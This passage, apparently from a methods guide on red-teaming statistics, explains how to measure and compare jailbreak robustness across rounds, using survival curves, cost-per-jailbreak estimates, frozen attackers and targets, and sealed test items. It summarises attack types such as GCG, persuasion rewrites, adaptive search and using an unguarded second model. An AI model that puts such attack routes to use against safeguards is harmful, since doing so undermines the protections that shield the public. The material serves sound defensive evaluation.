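Chouldechova and colleagues also checked whether elaborate jailbreaks work better than repeating a plain request. Chu and colleagues had compared 17 jailbreak methods, each with about 50 attempts per request, against a baseline of one plain attempt. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same 160 plain requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each at a high temperature, and 83% succeeded at least once. The best of the 17 methods had reached 88% on that model, and many of the others less than 60%.

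The two teams used different graders, so the 83% and the 88% are only roughly comparable. The 83% also doesn't measure danger, because this set of prompts included questions about dating apps. But the experiment is good evidence that anyone who gives a jailbreak 50 attempts should give the plain request 50 as well. Two rounds of a red-teaming programme likewise need the same *K* before their rates can be compared.

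Public contests also provide a measure of breaks per attempt. In Gray Swan's contest of November 2026, 4,508 people sent the models 5.7 million messages and broke them 157,308 times, a rate of 2.8%. The rate ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. These rates are calculated per message, so they don't show the share of goals achieved.

A model's break rate also depends on how participants spend their time. Only 1,179 participants achieved any break, and they averaged 133 each. Repeating a trick that works, if the rules allow it, raises the rate, while spending a day on a hard problem lowers it. In an earlier contest, run with the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), Gray Swan calculated the rate by dividing breaks by chats. Llama 3.3 70B's rate was 6.49%, but a chat can contain many messages, so this figure can't be compared with the 2026 figures.

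### Expert time

The hours of skilled work needed to break a system are easier to relate to a real attacker than a percentage is. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading systems released six months apart in 2024–2025. Finding a universal jailbreak for biological misuse took an expert 10 minutes on the earlier system, because a publicly known technique still worked. On the later system it took more than 7 hours and required a new technique. UK AISI puts the difference at about 40-fold.

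Results vary widely between systems, and between types of request for the same system. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a December 2025 talk on the Institute's testing, Davies described one model that took about 5 hours to break for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Among recent models from different developers, some took about 30 minutes and others about 5 hours. Davies also estimated that open-weight models are about 15 times easier to break than closed ones, because an attacker who has the model can remove its safeguards. By then, the Institute had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested.

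Attack time is, as Davies put it, "a pretty rough metric". It depends on who the expert is and what they already know. The 10 minutes mostly measured how well the earlier system's developer had kept up with public techniques. And once somebody publishes a universal jailbreak, the next attacker may need only minutes to use it, however long it took to discover.

The 40-fold figure is also weak because it rests on one success per system. The time needed to find a jailbreak depends partly on luck. A simple model of this time is the exponential distribution, in which the chance of success in the next minute is the same however long the search has already lasted. If two systems are equally hard to break, the chance under this model that one named in advance takes more than *r* times as long as the other is 1 / (1 + *r*). For *r* = 39, this is 1 in 40, or 2.5%. A 95% interval for the true ratio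 therefore runs from the observed ratio divided by 39 to the observed ratio multiplied by 39.

Seven hours is 42 times 10 minutes, so the interval runs from about 1.1 to 1,640. This is the author's calculation, not the Institute's. The interval supports the conclusion that the later system was harder to break, but gives little indication of how much harder. If five independent experts had broken each system and the ratio of their average times had again been 42, the interval would have been about 11 to 156. Real search times may not follow the exponential distribution, particularly if experts begin with a list of known techniques and succeed either almost immediately or only after a long time.

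UK AISI also looked at whether more capable models are harder to break. It compared models' scores on GPQA, a test of hard science questions, with the average success rate of attacks collected in its contest with Gray Swan. The relationship was weak (R² = 0.097), with differences in capability accounting for about 10% of the variation in robustness. Davies described the trend as slightly positive and attributed the large gains in robustness to developers' investment in safeguards, such as separate programs that screen requests and answers.

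A more capable model can be easier to attack if its safeguards have not improved as well. UK AISI gives the example of an attacker who writes in a language or code that the model understands but a weaker monitoring program does not. A red-teaming programme therefore cannot assume that a more capable model is safer.

### Tests that end without a success

Many tests stop before anyone breaks the system. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that some outside testers now have days instead of weeks with a model before its release, and often share a single connection that limits how many requests they can send. A test that stops before anyone succeeds gives a censored result, which shows only that breaking the system takes longer than the time spent.

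Suppose six red teamers each have up to 20 hours to make the reports desk's assistant recommend a false report. Three succeed, after 2, 5 and 12 hours. One leaves after 8 hours for other work, and two use all 20 hours without success. Averaging the three successes gives 6.3 hours, which makes the assistant look too easy to break because it leaves out the three people who didn't succeed. Treating all six as if they had succeeded when they stopped gives 11.2 hours, which is still too low.

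A survival curve uses the censored results correctly. It shows the estimated share of attackers who would still be without a success after a given time. At each success, the share is multiplied by the fraction of those still trying who did not succeed at that moment:

| Hours | Still trying | Successes | Share without a success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 1 | 5/6 = 83% |
| 5 | 5 | 1 | 83% × 4/5 = 67% |
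| 12 | 3 | 1 | 67% × 2/3 = 44% |

The red teamer who left after 8 hours counts among those still trying at 2 and 5 hours but not at 12. The curve falls below one half at 12 hours, which is the estimated median. If the exponential model holds, the average time to a success is the total time spent divided by the number of successes, here 67 / 3, or about 22 hours.

Both estimates assume that people stop for reasons unrelated to their chances of success. If red teamers tend to give up when they are stuck, those who remain are closest to success, and the curve will make the assistant look weaker than it is. The desk should therefore record why each person stopped. It should also record the goal, time and outcome of every attempt, so that it can cut the data from a longer autumn test to match the length of the spring one.

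The most extensive tests of this kind took place in early 2025 or shortly before. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes filters that screen a model's inputs and outputs, trained on AI-written examples of allowed and forbidden content. In the first trial, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours over two months attacking a prototype that guarded the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a single jailbreak that drew detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions, but nobody found one.

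The prototype also refused too many harmless requests and took a lot of computing power. Anthropic then built an updated version and tested it on 10,000 machine-written attack prompts. Of these, 4.4% succeeded, compared with 86% against the model without filters. Refusals in ordinary conversations rose by 0.38 percentage points, too little to be statistically significant in a sample of 5,000, and the system used 23.7% more computing power. The 3,000 hours of human attacks were on the prototype, not the updated version with the low refusal rate, although the two figures are often quoted together.

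In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to spend a week trying to make a guarded model answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody got past all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did after that. Anthropic judged one of their jailbreaks to be universal and another to be borderline. That is about one success per 3,700 hours if only the universal jailbreak counts, and one per 925 hours if all four do.

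Equally strong systems could have produced these two results, so they don't show that the system in the second trial was weaker. If people find universal jailbreaks at a steady rate of one per 3,700 hours, there is still about a 44% chance that they will find none in a 3,000-hour trial (author's calculation).

The public trial was also easier than a real attack in two ways. An automated grader immediately told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, which a real attacker could learn only by trying to follow the instructions. Anthropic left its filters unchanged all week, whereas in normal service it could investigate users who kept triggering them and close the gaps those users found. Hours in the trial also can't be equated with hours in UK AISI's comparison, because the trial involved 339 people averaging 11 hours each and the comparison involved one specialist working for 7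 hours.

### Requests and computing power

An attacker who uses software may care less about hours than about how many requests an attack needs. Counting requests also shows some differences that a success rate misses. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) describes one model that complies immediately and another that resists nine times before complying. Attacks on both have a 100% success rate within ten attempts, but the second model takes ten times as many requests.

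Requests also differ in how much computing they require. In one step of GCG, the attacker runs the model on 128 candidate strings before choosing one, while an attack based on ready-made templates needs a single response. Ehghaghi and colleagues therefore measure every attack in computing operations. Running a model with *N* parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) on a text of *L* tokens (word fragments) takes about 2 × *N* × *L* operations. They add up the operations for each step and plot the share of goals achieved against the average number of operations used. From this curve they read off the number needed to achieve half the goals.

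Researchers applied three attacks to ten open models of up to 8 billion parameters, with at most ten steps per goal. The template attack had similar success rates on the smallest and largest Qwen2.5 models tested, 99% and 94%. Reaching half the goals with it took 8.2 trillion operations on the small model and 22.8 trillion on the large one. The difference was much greater with the GCG attack, which took 20 trillion operations on the small model and 400 trillion on the large one.

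That twentyfold increase exaggerates how much harder the larger model is to break. The larger model has about 15 times as many parameters, so each step of GCG takes about 15 times as many operations even if the model is no harder to break. Most of the increase therefore comes from the extra computation needed to run a bigger model. Someone attacking a model on the developer's own computers would pay the developer's price per token instead of paying for that computation directly.

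The curves are more useful for judging repairs. Ehghaghi and colleagues compared the model Qwen3-4B with a version that had received extra safety training:

| Attack | Success within ten steps, original | Success within ten steps, safety-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Templates | 86% | 83% |
| Rewriting by another AI model | 98% | 75% |
| GCG | 36% | 67% |

The safety training helped against rewriting, made little difference against templates and left the model considerably more vulnerable to GCG. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that this is because the training used attacks in natural language, whereas GCG produces strings that no person would write. Against rewriting, the original model was harder to break when the attacker had little computing power, and the safety-trained model was harder to break only when the attacker had more. A developer who tested at only one level of computing power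 could therefore have concluded either that the training helped against rewriting or that it made the model weaker.

Ehghaghi and colleagues recorded the computing power needed as infinite when an attack never achieved half the goals. These results are better treated as censored, because the attack had only ten steps. Against one model with an "infinite" result, the attack still achieved 42% of goals. They also note that they relied on an automated grader and did not try attacks designed to defeat a particular defence, which would probably have succeeded more often.

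### The price of a jailbreak

Different kinds of attempts to break a model can be compared by how much money they cost, and FAR.AI ranks models this way on its AI Security Leaderboard. To arrive at the prices, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (*AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026) collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly adapted from public sources, and combined them at random into 1,000 candidates. They tried every candidate on eight requests in each of five domains. Candidates that succeeded on at least half went on to 24 new requests, and those that did so again went on to the full set of 72. A candidate counted as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least 75% of the full set.

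The simplest way to price a universal jailbreak is to divide the amount spent on testing a model by the number of universal jailbreaks found. In July 2026, this price was $58 for Grok 4.5 (63 found) and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro (18 found). *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* gives a price of $24 for Grok in cybersecurity alone. The tests found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and FAR.AI estimates that finding one would cost more than $14,000.

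According to the technical report, $58 is the price of a jailbreak that is universal in at least one domain, and the random search found no universal jailbreak for Grok in biology. The announcement, however, describes the $58 attack as working in every domain tested.

An attacker needs only one jailbreak, so Timm and colleagues also estimate the cost of finding the first:

cost = price per attempt × attempts per candidate × candidates tried

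Their attacker tries each candidate on 8 requests and confirms only the promising ones on 103. That is the number needed to distinguish, with reasonable confidence, a jailbreak that works on 85% of requests from one that works on 75%. If one candidate in ten passes the first stage, the attacker makes on average 8 + 0.1 × 95, or 17.5, attempts per candidate instead of 103. A further correction raises the price when the successful candidates are near-copies of one another. The results were:

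| Domain | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | $307 | over $14,200 |
| Biological | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $393 | over $14,200 |
| Explosives | $164 | $316 | over $14,200 |
| Cybersecurity | $206 | $581 | over $14,200 |

An attacker who skipped the first stage and tested every candidate fully would pay $954 to break Grok in cybersecurity. The same experiment therefore gives a price of $24, $206 or $954, depending on the assumptions about the attacker. Timm and colleagues found that the order of the models stayed the same when they varied their assumptions, so the ranking is more trustworthy than any of the prices.

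The $14,200 figure is a censored result expressed in dollars. It is the same wherever the search found nothing, including for Grok and Gemini in biology, so it reflects the size of the search more than the strength of a particular model. The "more than a hundredfold" gap that FAR.AI announced compares an estimate for Grok with a lower limit for the two strongest models, so the real gap could be far larger.

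Grader error may partly explain why biology looks so secure. In a sample that people checked, the automated grader missed a third of the real successes in that domain. At that rate, even a jailbreak that worked on every biology request would score about 67% on average, below the 75% threshold. Ten jailbreaks chosen by an expert still met the threshold against the older Grok 4.3, but grader error may well have excluded others that worked.

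FAR.AI acknowledges other limits. The prices assume an attacker who already has its tools. The tests leave out attacks that adapt to the model's responses, which cost more but can work better against strong defences. The graders checked that answers were specific and relevant, but not that they were correct.

The attacker's skill affects the results most. In addition to the random search, one experienced red teamer put together 500 combinations by hand, without tailoring them to any particular model. Against Grok 4.5, 385 of these (77%) were universal in at least one domain, compared with 6% of the random candidates. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, the rates were 46% for the expert and 2% for the random search. Neither method produced a universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

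With the same tools, that expert would probably need only one or two candidates to break Grok, and would spend much less than $58 on requests. The main expense would then be the expert's time, which FAR.AI's prices do not include. At an assumed wage of $150 an hour, the 7 hours in UK AISI's comparison would cost $1,050 in labour alone. A programme that reports a price should therefore list labour and computing separately, because automation can make one much cheaper between rounds while the other stays the same.

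## Comparing one round with the next

In FAR.AI's tests, the expert broke Grok 4.5 with 77% of the combinations tried, while the random search broke it with 6%. A programme's attack success rate can therefore change a lot when the red team changes between rounds, even if the model stays the same. To tell whether a lower rate comes from a stronger model or from a weaker or hurried red team, the programme has to keep old versions of both and test them again alongside the new ones.

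### When the red team gets stronger

In November 2026 Anthropic published results from Anvil, an automated red-teaming system built on its model Claude. Anvil runs many independent attack sessions at once, and each session adapts its requests to the target's replies. Anthropic compared Anvil with its best earlier tool on similar budgets. Anvil succeeded on 118 of 124 cyberattack tasks and the older tool on 75, according to *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology news outlet 智东西.

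The attack success rate was therefore 60% with the older tool and 95% with Anvil. Measured as the share of tasks on which the attacker failed, robustness fell from 40% to 5%, although nobody had weakened the target. A programme that used the older tool in spring and Anvil in autumn would have reported a large drop in robustness.

Luck can't explain a gap this large. Anvil failed on only six tasks, so the older tool can have completed at most six that Anvil did not. Anvil must have completed between 43 and 49 tasks that the older tool failed. Part of the gain may come from better access, because Anvil can probe the scores that the target's filters assign, and the older tool could not. An outside attacker usually sees only whether a request went through. A programme should therefore record what information its attack tool can access as well as what it spends.

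Attackers also improve when the model behind them does. Anvil usually broke its targets more often when Anthropic ran it on a stronger version of Claude. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) tested different attacker models against one defender, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, giving them all the same frozen collection of strategies. More capable models attacked better, and the strongest was particularly good at wording requests to avoid suspicion. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025) presents a way to predict the attack success rate from the gap between the attacker's and the target's scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. A red team that moves to the latest model every few months should expect to find more, even if the target stays the same.

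The attacker model's own safeguards can have the opposite effect. When Anthropic left them on, they blocked up to 97% of Anvil's sessions, most of them at the first request. A red team that overlooked this would credit the target with refusals that came from the attacker model.

### People and software as attackers

Anthropic had relied on contractors and bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for the weaknesses they find. In one bounty programme for its biological safeguards, testers spent 430 hours over more than seven weeks on eight questions. They found a severe jailbreak for one question and weaker ones for three.

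Anvil attacked the same eight questions, each under three generations of filters, for a total of 24 combinations. Radar Digital's *Anthropic outperforms humans in 23 of 24 safety tests* (2026) explains that Anthropic compared the results with the best human submissions from programmes held between April and September 2026. In 24 to 48 hours, Anvil found a more severe jailbreak in 23 combinations and an equally severe one in the other. Because the combinations share only eight questions, they are weaker evidence than 24 separate tests would be. Anvil's jailbreaks were also more severe on average for the same number of requests, so its advantage did not come only from making more requests. But people used 18 kinds of strategy that Anvil did not, which is a good reason to keep them on the red team.

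The comparison in cybersecurity depended on the definition of success. Anthropic chose six tasks and four guarded versions of its models, again making 24 combinations. Outside experts tried 22 of them and reported breaking 11. Anthropic then read the attack records and found that in 9 of the 11 cases, the experts had used a second model, with weaker safeguards or none, to write or run the attack code. Its strict definition required the guarded model to carry out every step itself. Under that definition, the experts had broken 2 of 22, or 9% instead of 50%. Anvil broke all 24 under the strict definition, taking between half an hour and three and a half hours for each.

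A criminal would be willing to use a second model, so the experts' looser definition is a better measure of the danger to a victim. The strict definition is better for measuring the target's safeguards, because a break that depends on an unguarded second model may mainly reflect what that model can do. A fair comparison between experts and Anvil requires giving both the rule before they start. Experts who don't know the rule have no reason to avoid using a second model, and these experts might have broken some of those nine combinations without one, so the figure of 2 in 22 is best read as the least they could have achieved under the strict rule.

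Anthropic also tested how easily attackers could extract a model's hidden reasoning, the working it does before it answers. Anvil needed 435 requests for its first substantial leak, and human experts needed about 102,200, 235 times as many. Each figure rests on a single success, so under the exponential model used earlier for attack times, a 95% interval for the true ratio would run from about 6 to about 9,200 (author's calculation). Anvil's later results are stronger evidence. After as many requests as the experts needed for their first leak, it had succeeded on at least 38 of 76 tasks.

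### Old and new attackers against old and new models

Suppose a developer tests a model in spring, repairs it, and tests it again in autumn with a better attack tool. In spring the attacker achieves 60% of the goals, and in autumn 75%. The repair seems to have made things worse. But the developer has kept the spring model and the spring tool, and runs the two missing combinations:

| | Spring model | Autumn model |
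|---|---|---|
| Spring tool | 60% | 35% |
| Autumn tool | 95% | 75% |

Comparing the rates within a row shows the effect of the repair, because the attacker is the same. The repair lowered the rate by 25 percentage points against the spring tool and by 20 against the autumn tool. The attacker's gain is the difference within a column, where the model is the same, and it was 35 points before the repair and 40 after it. The apparent loss of 15 points is the attacker's gain minus the effect of the repair, which can be calculated as either 40 − 25 or 35 − 20.

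The repair cut the old tool's successes by 42% and the new tool's by 21%. A developer should report both figures. The figure for the new tool is the better guide to the coming months, because real attackers will get better tools too. If the repair had reduced only the old tool's successes, it would probably have blocked little beyond the methods that tool used most.

Freezing an attack tool means saving its model, instructions, strategies, budget and scoring program. Freezing a target means saving its model, filters and settings. Outside testers can store an open-weight attack model themselves, but they depend on the developer to keep an old target available.

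A human red team's skill can't be held constant between rounds. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK's AI Security Institute, tested several successive versions of the company's filters. Sustained collaboration let the testers build deep expertise in the system and find more complex weaknesses, but it also meant that later versions faced testers who knew the system better. The autumn team should therefore attack both models in the same weeks, in random order and without knowing which is which. The team's skill then affects both results, although what it learns on one model may still help it with the other.

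Comparisons between separate human trials are much weaker. Anthropic reported in January 2026 that in more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming against a later version of its filters, no attack got answers to all eight target questions that were as detailed as an unprotected model's. The public trial of February 2025 had produced one clearly universal jailbreak in about 3,700 hours. At that rate, testers would have a 63% chance of finding none in 1,700 hours (author's calculation). The later filters may well be stronger, but the difference between the two totals is little evidence of it.

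### Fable 5 and Fable 5.1

A revised version of *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* adds a third Anthropic model, Fable 5.1, to the original two. The comparison is careful, but two cells of the table are missing.

Researchers confirmed 1,315 harmful responses from Opus 4.8, 620 from Fable 5 and 1,282 from Fable 5.1, but these totals are misleading because they had run only two of their four families of attack on Fable 5.1. They therefore based the main comparison on those two, adaptive search and persuasion, with the same 7,826 harmful requests for every model. In an adaptive search, an attacker model keeps rewriting its request in response to the target's replies, while in a persuasion attack it rewrites the request once, for example by giving it a professional purpose.

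| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive search | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| Persuasion | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| Both together | 5.8% | 2.7% | 8.2% |

On these figures the newest model is the easiest to break, and most of its decline from Fable 5 is in resistance to persuasion.

The graders changed between the two versions of the study. In the original panel of three, one judge confirmed 99% to 100% of the responses it saw, so in practice a response needed only one of the other two votes for a majority. The revised study uses five judges and requires four to agree. The researchers also regraded the older results with this panel. Without any new attacks, the rate under adaptive search dropped from 11.5% to 8.5% for Opus 4.8 and from 6.1% to 5.0% for Fable 5. Comparing the original 6.1% for Fable 5 with the new 8.8% for Fable 5.1 would therefore understate the increase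 by almost a third.

Because the researchers kept each judge's verdict, they could also vary the number of votes required. Fable 5 was the hardest to break at every setting. Fable 5.1 was easier to break than Opus 4.8 when at least three judges had to agree, but harder when one or two votes were enough, so any claim comparing those two models has to state the voting rule.

The attacker changed as well. The researchers attacked Fable 5 with a version of the open-weight model Qwen3 32B and Fable 5.1 with a version of the newer Qwen3.8 27B, both altered so that they would not refuse. They offer three reasons for thinking that this does not explain the whole difference:

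- **Uneven effects:** a better attacker should do better with every kind of attack, but the gap was far larger for persuasion.
- **An improvement:** Fable 5.1's rate on child-safety requests under adaptive search fell from 10.2% to 5.5%, and a stronger attacker should not make a model look safer.
- **Similar attackers:** the two attacker models are close in size and come from the same family.

The argument from uneven effects is weaker than it looks. A newer attacker may have improved at persuasive writing in particular, and the prompt-injection experiment with Gemini 4 Argon suggests that wording is one of the things stronger attackers do better. The child-safety result has another possible explanation. In Fable 5.1's adaptive search, the attacker model also did the first scoring, which a different model did in the other tests. Any successes it missed never reached the judges, which would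 also have lowered the rate.

Even so, the rise from 0.4% to 7.6% is probably too large to be explained by the change of attacker alone. The researchers defend the direction of the change but treat its size as uncertain. They have not run the newer attacker against Fable 5, which would show how much of the rise came from the change of attacker. For persuasion, this would take only 7,826 attempts.

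Fable 5 gave a non-empty reply to 56% of the attempts and Fable 5.1 to 76%. Among attempts that drew a reply, adaptive search succeeded on 9.7% for Fable 5 and 12.1% for Fable 5.1, a much smaller gap than across all attempts. The gap under persuasion remained wide, at 0.7% and 9.5%. The study concludes that Fable 5 did better under adaptive search largely because it declined to reply more often.

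This adjustment helps explain the difference, but the advantage is still real. Every request in the test was harmful, so not replying was acceptable, and the two models replied to different sets of attempts.

### Anchor, fresh and sealed items

The test items need as much care as the attacker. In every round, a programme should repeat some items unchanged, as anchors, and write some new ones. It should also keep a separate set hidden from everyone who repairs the model.

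Suppose the reports desk builds a larger test for its assistant, with 100 anchor reports and, in autumn, 100 fresh ones of the same general kind. It keeps the spring assistant so that it can run both versions. The table gives the number of reports that mislead each version:

| | Spring assistant | Autumn assistant |
|---|---|---|
| 100 anchor reports | 30 | 10 |
| 100 fresh reports | 40 | 24 |

The fresh autumn reports were harder than the spring ones, misleading the old assistant 40 times compared with 30 in spring. If the desk had used only fresh reports in autumn and had not kept the old assistant, it could have compared only the 30 spring failures with the new assistant's 24 in autumn, and would have concluded that the assistant had barely improved. The new assistant made 40% fewer errors than the old one on the fresh reports and 67% fewer on the anchors, which suggests that some of the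 repair applies only to reports the developers already knew.

The desk can also use the anchors to check whether the grading or the settings have changed. If it runs the frozen spring assistant on the anchors again and gets 40 failures instead of about 30, they probably have, and the desk should find out how before it compares anything else.

Giving both versions the same items also reduces random error. Suppose the new assistant correctly handles 20 of the 40 fresh reports that misled the old one, but is misled by 4 that the old one handled correctly. The net improvement is 16 points, with a standard error of about 4.6 points, compared with about 6.5 if each version had been given a separate set of 100 reports. The desk can also examine the 4 new failures, which an overall rate would not show.

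Sealed items are for the final check, after the developers have chosen the version they intend to release. Once the developers use the results to make further repairs, those items are no longer sealed. They can then serve as anchors, and the programme has to write and seal new items.

Good new items can be expensive. Axios reports that a client asked the testing company EquiStamp for a harder cybersecurity test based on serious, unpublished software flaws. EquiStamp's chief executive, Chris Canal, said that one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000 and that the company would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. A programme with a small budget may do better to keep a few dozen expensive items secret for several rounds than to publish them after one.

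### Replayed attacks, adaptive attacks and live traffic

Anthropic used Anvil to improve the filters that stop people from extracting hidden reasoning. To check the new filters, Anthropic replayed a fixed set of earlier attack requests, let Anvil adapt its attacks to each version, and measured how often extraction succeeded in real requests to its models.

The share of replayed attacks that the filters missed fell from 31.5% to 0.4%, an almost 80-fold reduction. Replay takes little effort, gives every version the same attacks and quickly exposes a repair that has stopped working. But a real attacker will change a request that fails. The developers may also have built the filters with the replayed attacks in mind, in which case a low miss rate mostly shows that the filters recognise those attacks.

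For the adaptive test, Anthropic counted the requests Anvil needed before half of its sessions had produced a substantial leak. The number rose from 2,631 to 9,003 for Opus 5.5 and from 1,254 to 3,764 for Fable 5.1, so the new filters roughly tripled the number of requests needed. This improvement is far smaller than the replay result, but it is the better estimate of what a determined attacker would face. It still describes only one attacker, which may miss weaknesses that others would find.

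In live traffic, the success rate of attempts to extract reasoning fell from 18.6% to 8.1% for Opus 5 and from 33.8% to 0% for Fable 5.1. Live traffic contains the attackers who matter, and no test designer chose their goals or methods. It is also the hardest of the three to interpret, because the mix of attackers changes over time. If the most skilled ones leave after the filters improve, the success rate falls further than the filters alone would have lowered it. The success rate also omits leaks that nobody detects.

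The meaning of a 0% success rate depends on the number of attempts. After *n* independent attempts without a success, the 95% upper confidence limit for the true rate is roughly 3 / *n*. The true rate could still be as high as about 10% after 30 attempts, or about 0.1% after 3,000.

Anthropic cautions that it made several other improvements to its safeguards in the same period, so the fall seen in live traffic can't all be attributed to Anvil. It claims only that the results in Anvil's tests and in live traffic moved together. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a safeguard that Anthropic has used since June 2026, in which Claude briefly assesses the safety of each conversation after responding. This method has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had missed. The paper does not connect it with Anvil, but it shows why changes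 in live traffic are hard to interpret. A monitor like this can reduce successful attacks if staff act on its warnings, but it can also raise the recorded number by detecting more of them.

A provider could isolate the new filters' effect by applying them to a random half of its accounts for a few weeks, because any other changes would affect both halves. The provider would knowingly leave the remaining accounts with weaker filters, so this method is suitable only where a successful attack does limited harm.

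Adaptive tests take time, which outside testers increasingly lack. Anthropic built a library of 79 sessions, each pairing a task with a strategy that had worked on it before. Starting from these sessions cut an evaluation from about a day to three hours and still ranked versions of the filters in the same order of strength. The library is a practical way to compare versions before a deadline. It could mislead if developers tuned the filters to those 79 sessions, so someone should occasionally run the full search to check that the order still holds. If a new model gets a shorter test than its predecessor, the programme should cut the older data to the same length.

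### Overfitting to known attacks

A repair overfits when it works on the attacks that guided it but fails on others that differ only slightly. This can happen without anyone cheating. Suppose a developer tries 50 versions of a repair, each with a true score of 90, on a test with a random error of 1.5 points. The highest of the 50 scores will be about 93.4 on average, by luck alone, and the version that got it will score about 90 on new questions.

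Skye and Eam (November 2026) guarded against this in *Blue-teaming AI Through Safety Hillclimbing* by using a development set and a sealed set of questions. They started with a version of Gemma 4 12B, an open-weight Google model, that somebody had altered to remove its tendency to refuse. An AI agent, OpenAI's GPT 6.1 Sol, had 12 hours to make it safe again. The agent wrote examples of good behaviour, trained a new version on them, tested it on the 338 development questions and used the results to make the next one. Skye and Eam withheld the 337 sealed questions until the agent had committed to one version, candidate 53.

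They also set limits that a high overall score could not override. In particular, a candidate could not raise refusals of harmless requests by more than five percentage points. Another model graded every answer three times. The results on the sealed questions were:

| | Official Gemma | Refusals removed | Candidate 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful help, share of verdicts | 3.9% | 70.9% | 0.2% |
| Harmless requests refused, share of verdicts | 2.3% | 0% | 7.2% |
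| Combined score | 79.5 | 45.5 | 93.3 |

The reduction in harmful help clearly carried over to questions the agent had never used. However, the limit on refusals did not hold. The refusal rate rose by 7.2 points, an increase the combined score does not show.

Exceeding the limit is weaker evidence of overfitting than it appears. The 348 verdicts on harmless requests came from 116 questions graded three times each. If the three verdicts on a question usually agree, the standard error is about 2.4 points (author's calculation), so the true increase could be just below five points. Settling this would have taken several hundred harmless questions.

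Both sets of questions came from the same two public tests, XSTest and StrongREJECT. The sealed set therefore tested the candidate on new questions of a familiar kind, and could not show whether it would resist a new kind of attack. Skye and Eam suggest adding unseen families of scenarios and testing on other models.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) went further in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*. Their AI agents also improved models by repeatedly testing them on public benchmarks, for ten kinds of failure including deception and compliance with jailbreaks. The improvements from the best methods carried over to a benchmark the agents had not used, to simulated conversations of several turns, and to models up to 4.7 times larger. This is better evidence of a general repair than a high score on sealed questions from the original source, but none of the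 checks involved an attacker who studies the repaired model to find a way round the repair.

### Keeping track of repairs

A programme also needs to track individual weaknesses from one round to the next. Suppose the red team reports 40 weaknesses and the developers mark 32 (80%) as repaired. The red team repeats its original attacks on those 32 weaknesses, and the attacks fail on 28. It then tries variations of the attacks on those 28 and succeeds on 6. That leaves only 22 of the original 40 weaknesses (55%) with repairs that passed both checks. The programme should report all these figures, since the developers' count alone would make the repairs look more successful than they were.

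One failed retest is weak evidence that an attack has been fixed, because a model's answers vary. If an attack originally worked on one attempt in five, a single retest will fail 80% of the time even if nobody has repaired anything. Fourteen failures in a row would happen only about 4% of the time (0.8^14), so the red team should retest at least 14 times before it marks the attack as fixed. An attack that rarely worked needs many more retests.

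Old weaknesses can return when developers retrain a model or replace a filter. The red team should rerun all its past attacks on every release, including minor ones. If the persuasion result for Fable 5.1 is even partly due to the model, this minor update lost much of its predecessor's resistance.

Some repairs block one attack, while others remove the fault behind a whole group of attacks. Anthropic's work with the US and UK institutes included both. Testers found that certain false annotations could get a text past the filters, and Anthropic patched that weakness. The testers also developed a universal jailbreak that disguised harmful exchanges from the filters, and Anthropic restructured its safeguards to deal with the whole class of weakness.

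The institutes kept searching after the redesign. By September 2025 they had built an automated system that improved attacks step by step, and had used it to turn a less effective jailbreak into an effective universal one. A programme that closes minor findings because they do little harm may be discarding the starting points for serious ones.

Anthropic's account lists these repairs without giving attack success rates before and after, so it is evidence that the testing changed the defence, but it doesn't show by how much. To measure the change, a red team could write 30 new variations on the original attack and run them against the old and new versions of the defence. If 12 succeed against the old version and 11 against the new one, the developers have patched only a single attack. If only 2 succeed against the new version, they have probably fixed the underlying fault.

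## Estimating the weaknesses not yet found

Retesting covers only the weaknesses that a red team has already found. Sponsors also want to know which weaknesses remain, especially after a round in which every attack failed. 智东西 reports that two teams of outside experts spent more than 225 hours and sent more than 42,000 requests to Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 without finding a universal jailbreak for cyberattacks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that red teams often miss bugs, particularly when they have limited access or resources.

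### What a clean round proves

Suppose a system fails on a share *p* of all requests of some kind, and a tester draws *n* of them independently at random. The chance that none of them produces a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, the tester sets this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, which gives the upper limit of about 3 / *n* already applied to live traffic. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 trials without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1%. One failure in 300 trials raises the limit to about 1.6%, and two raise it to about 2.1%.

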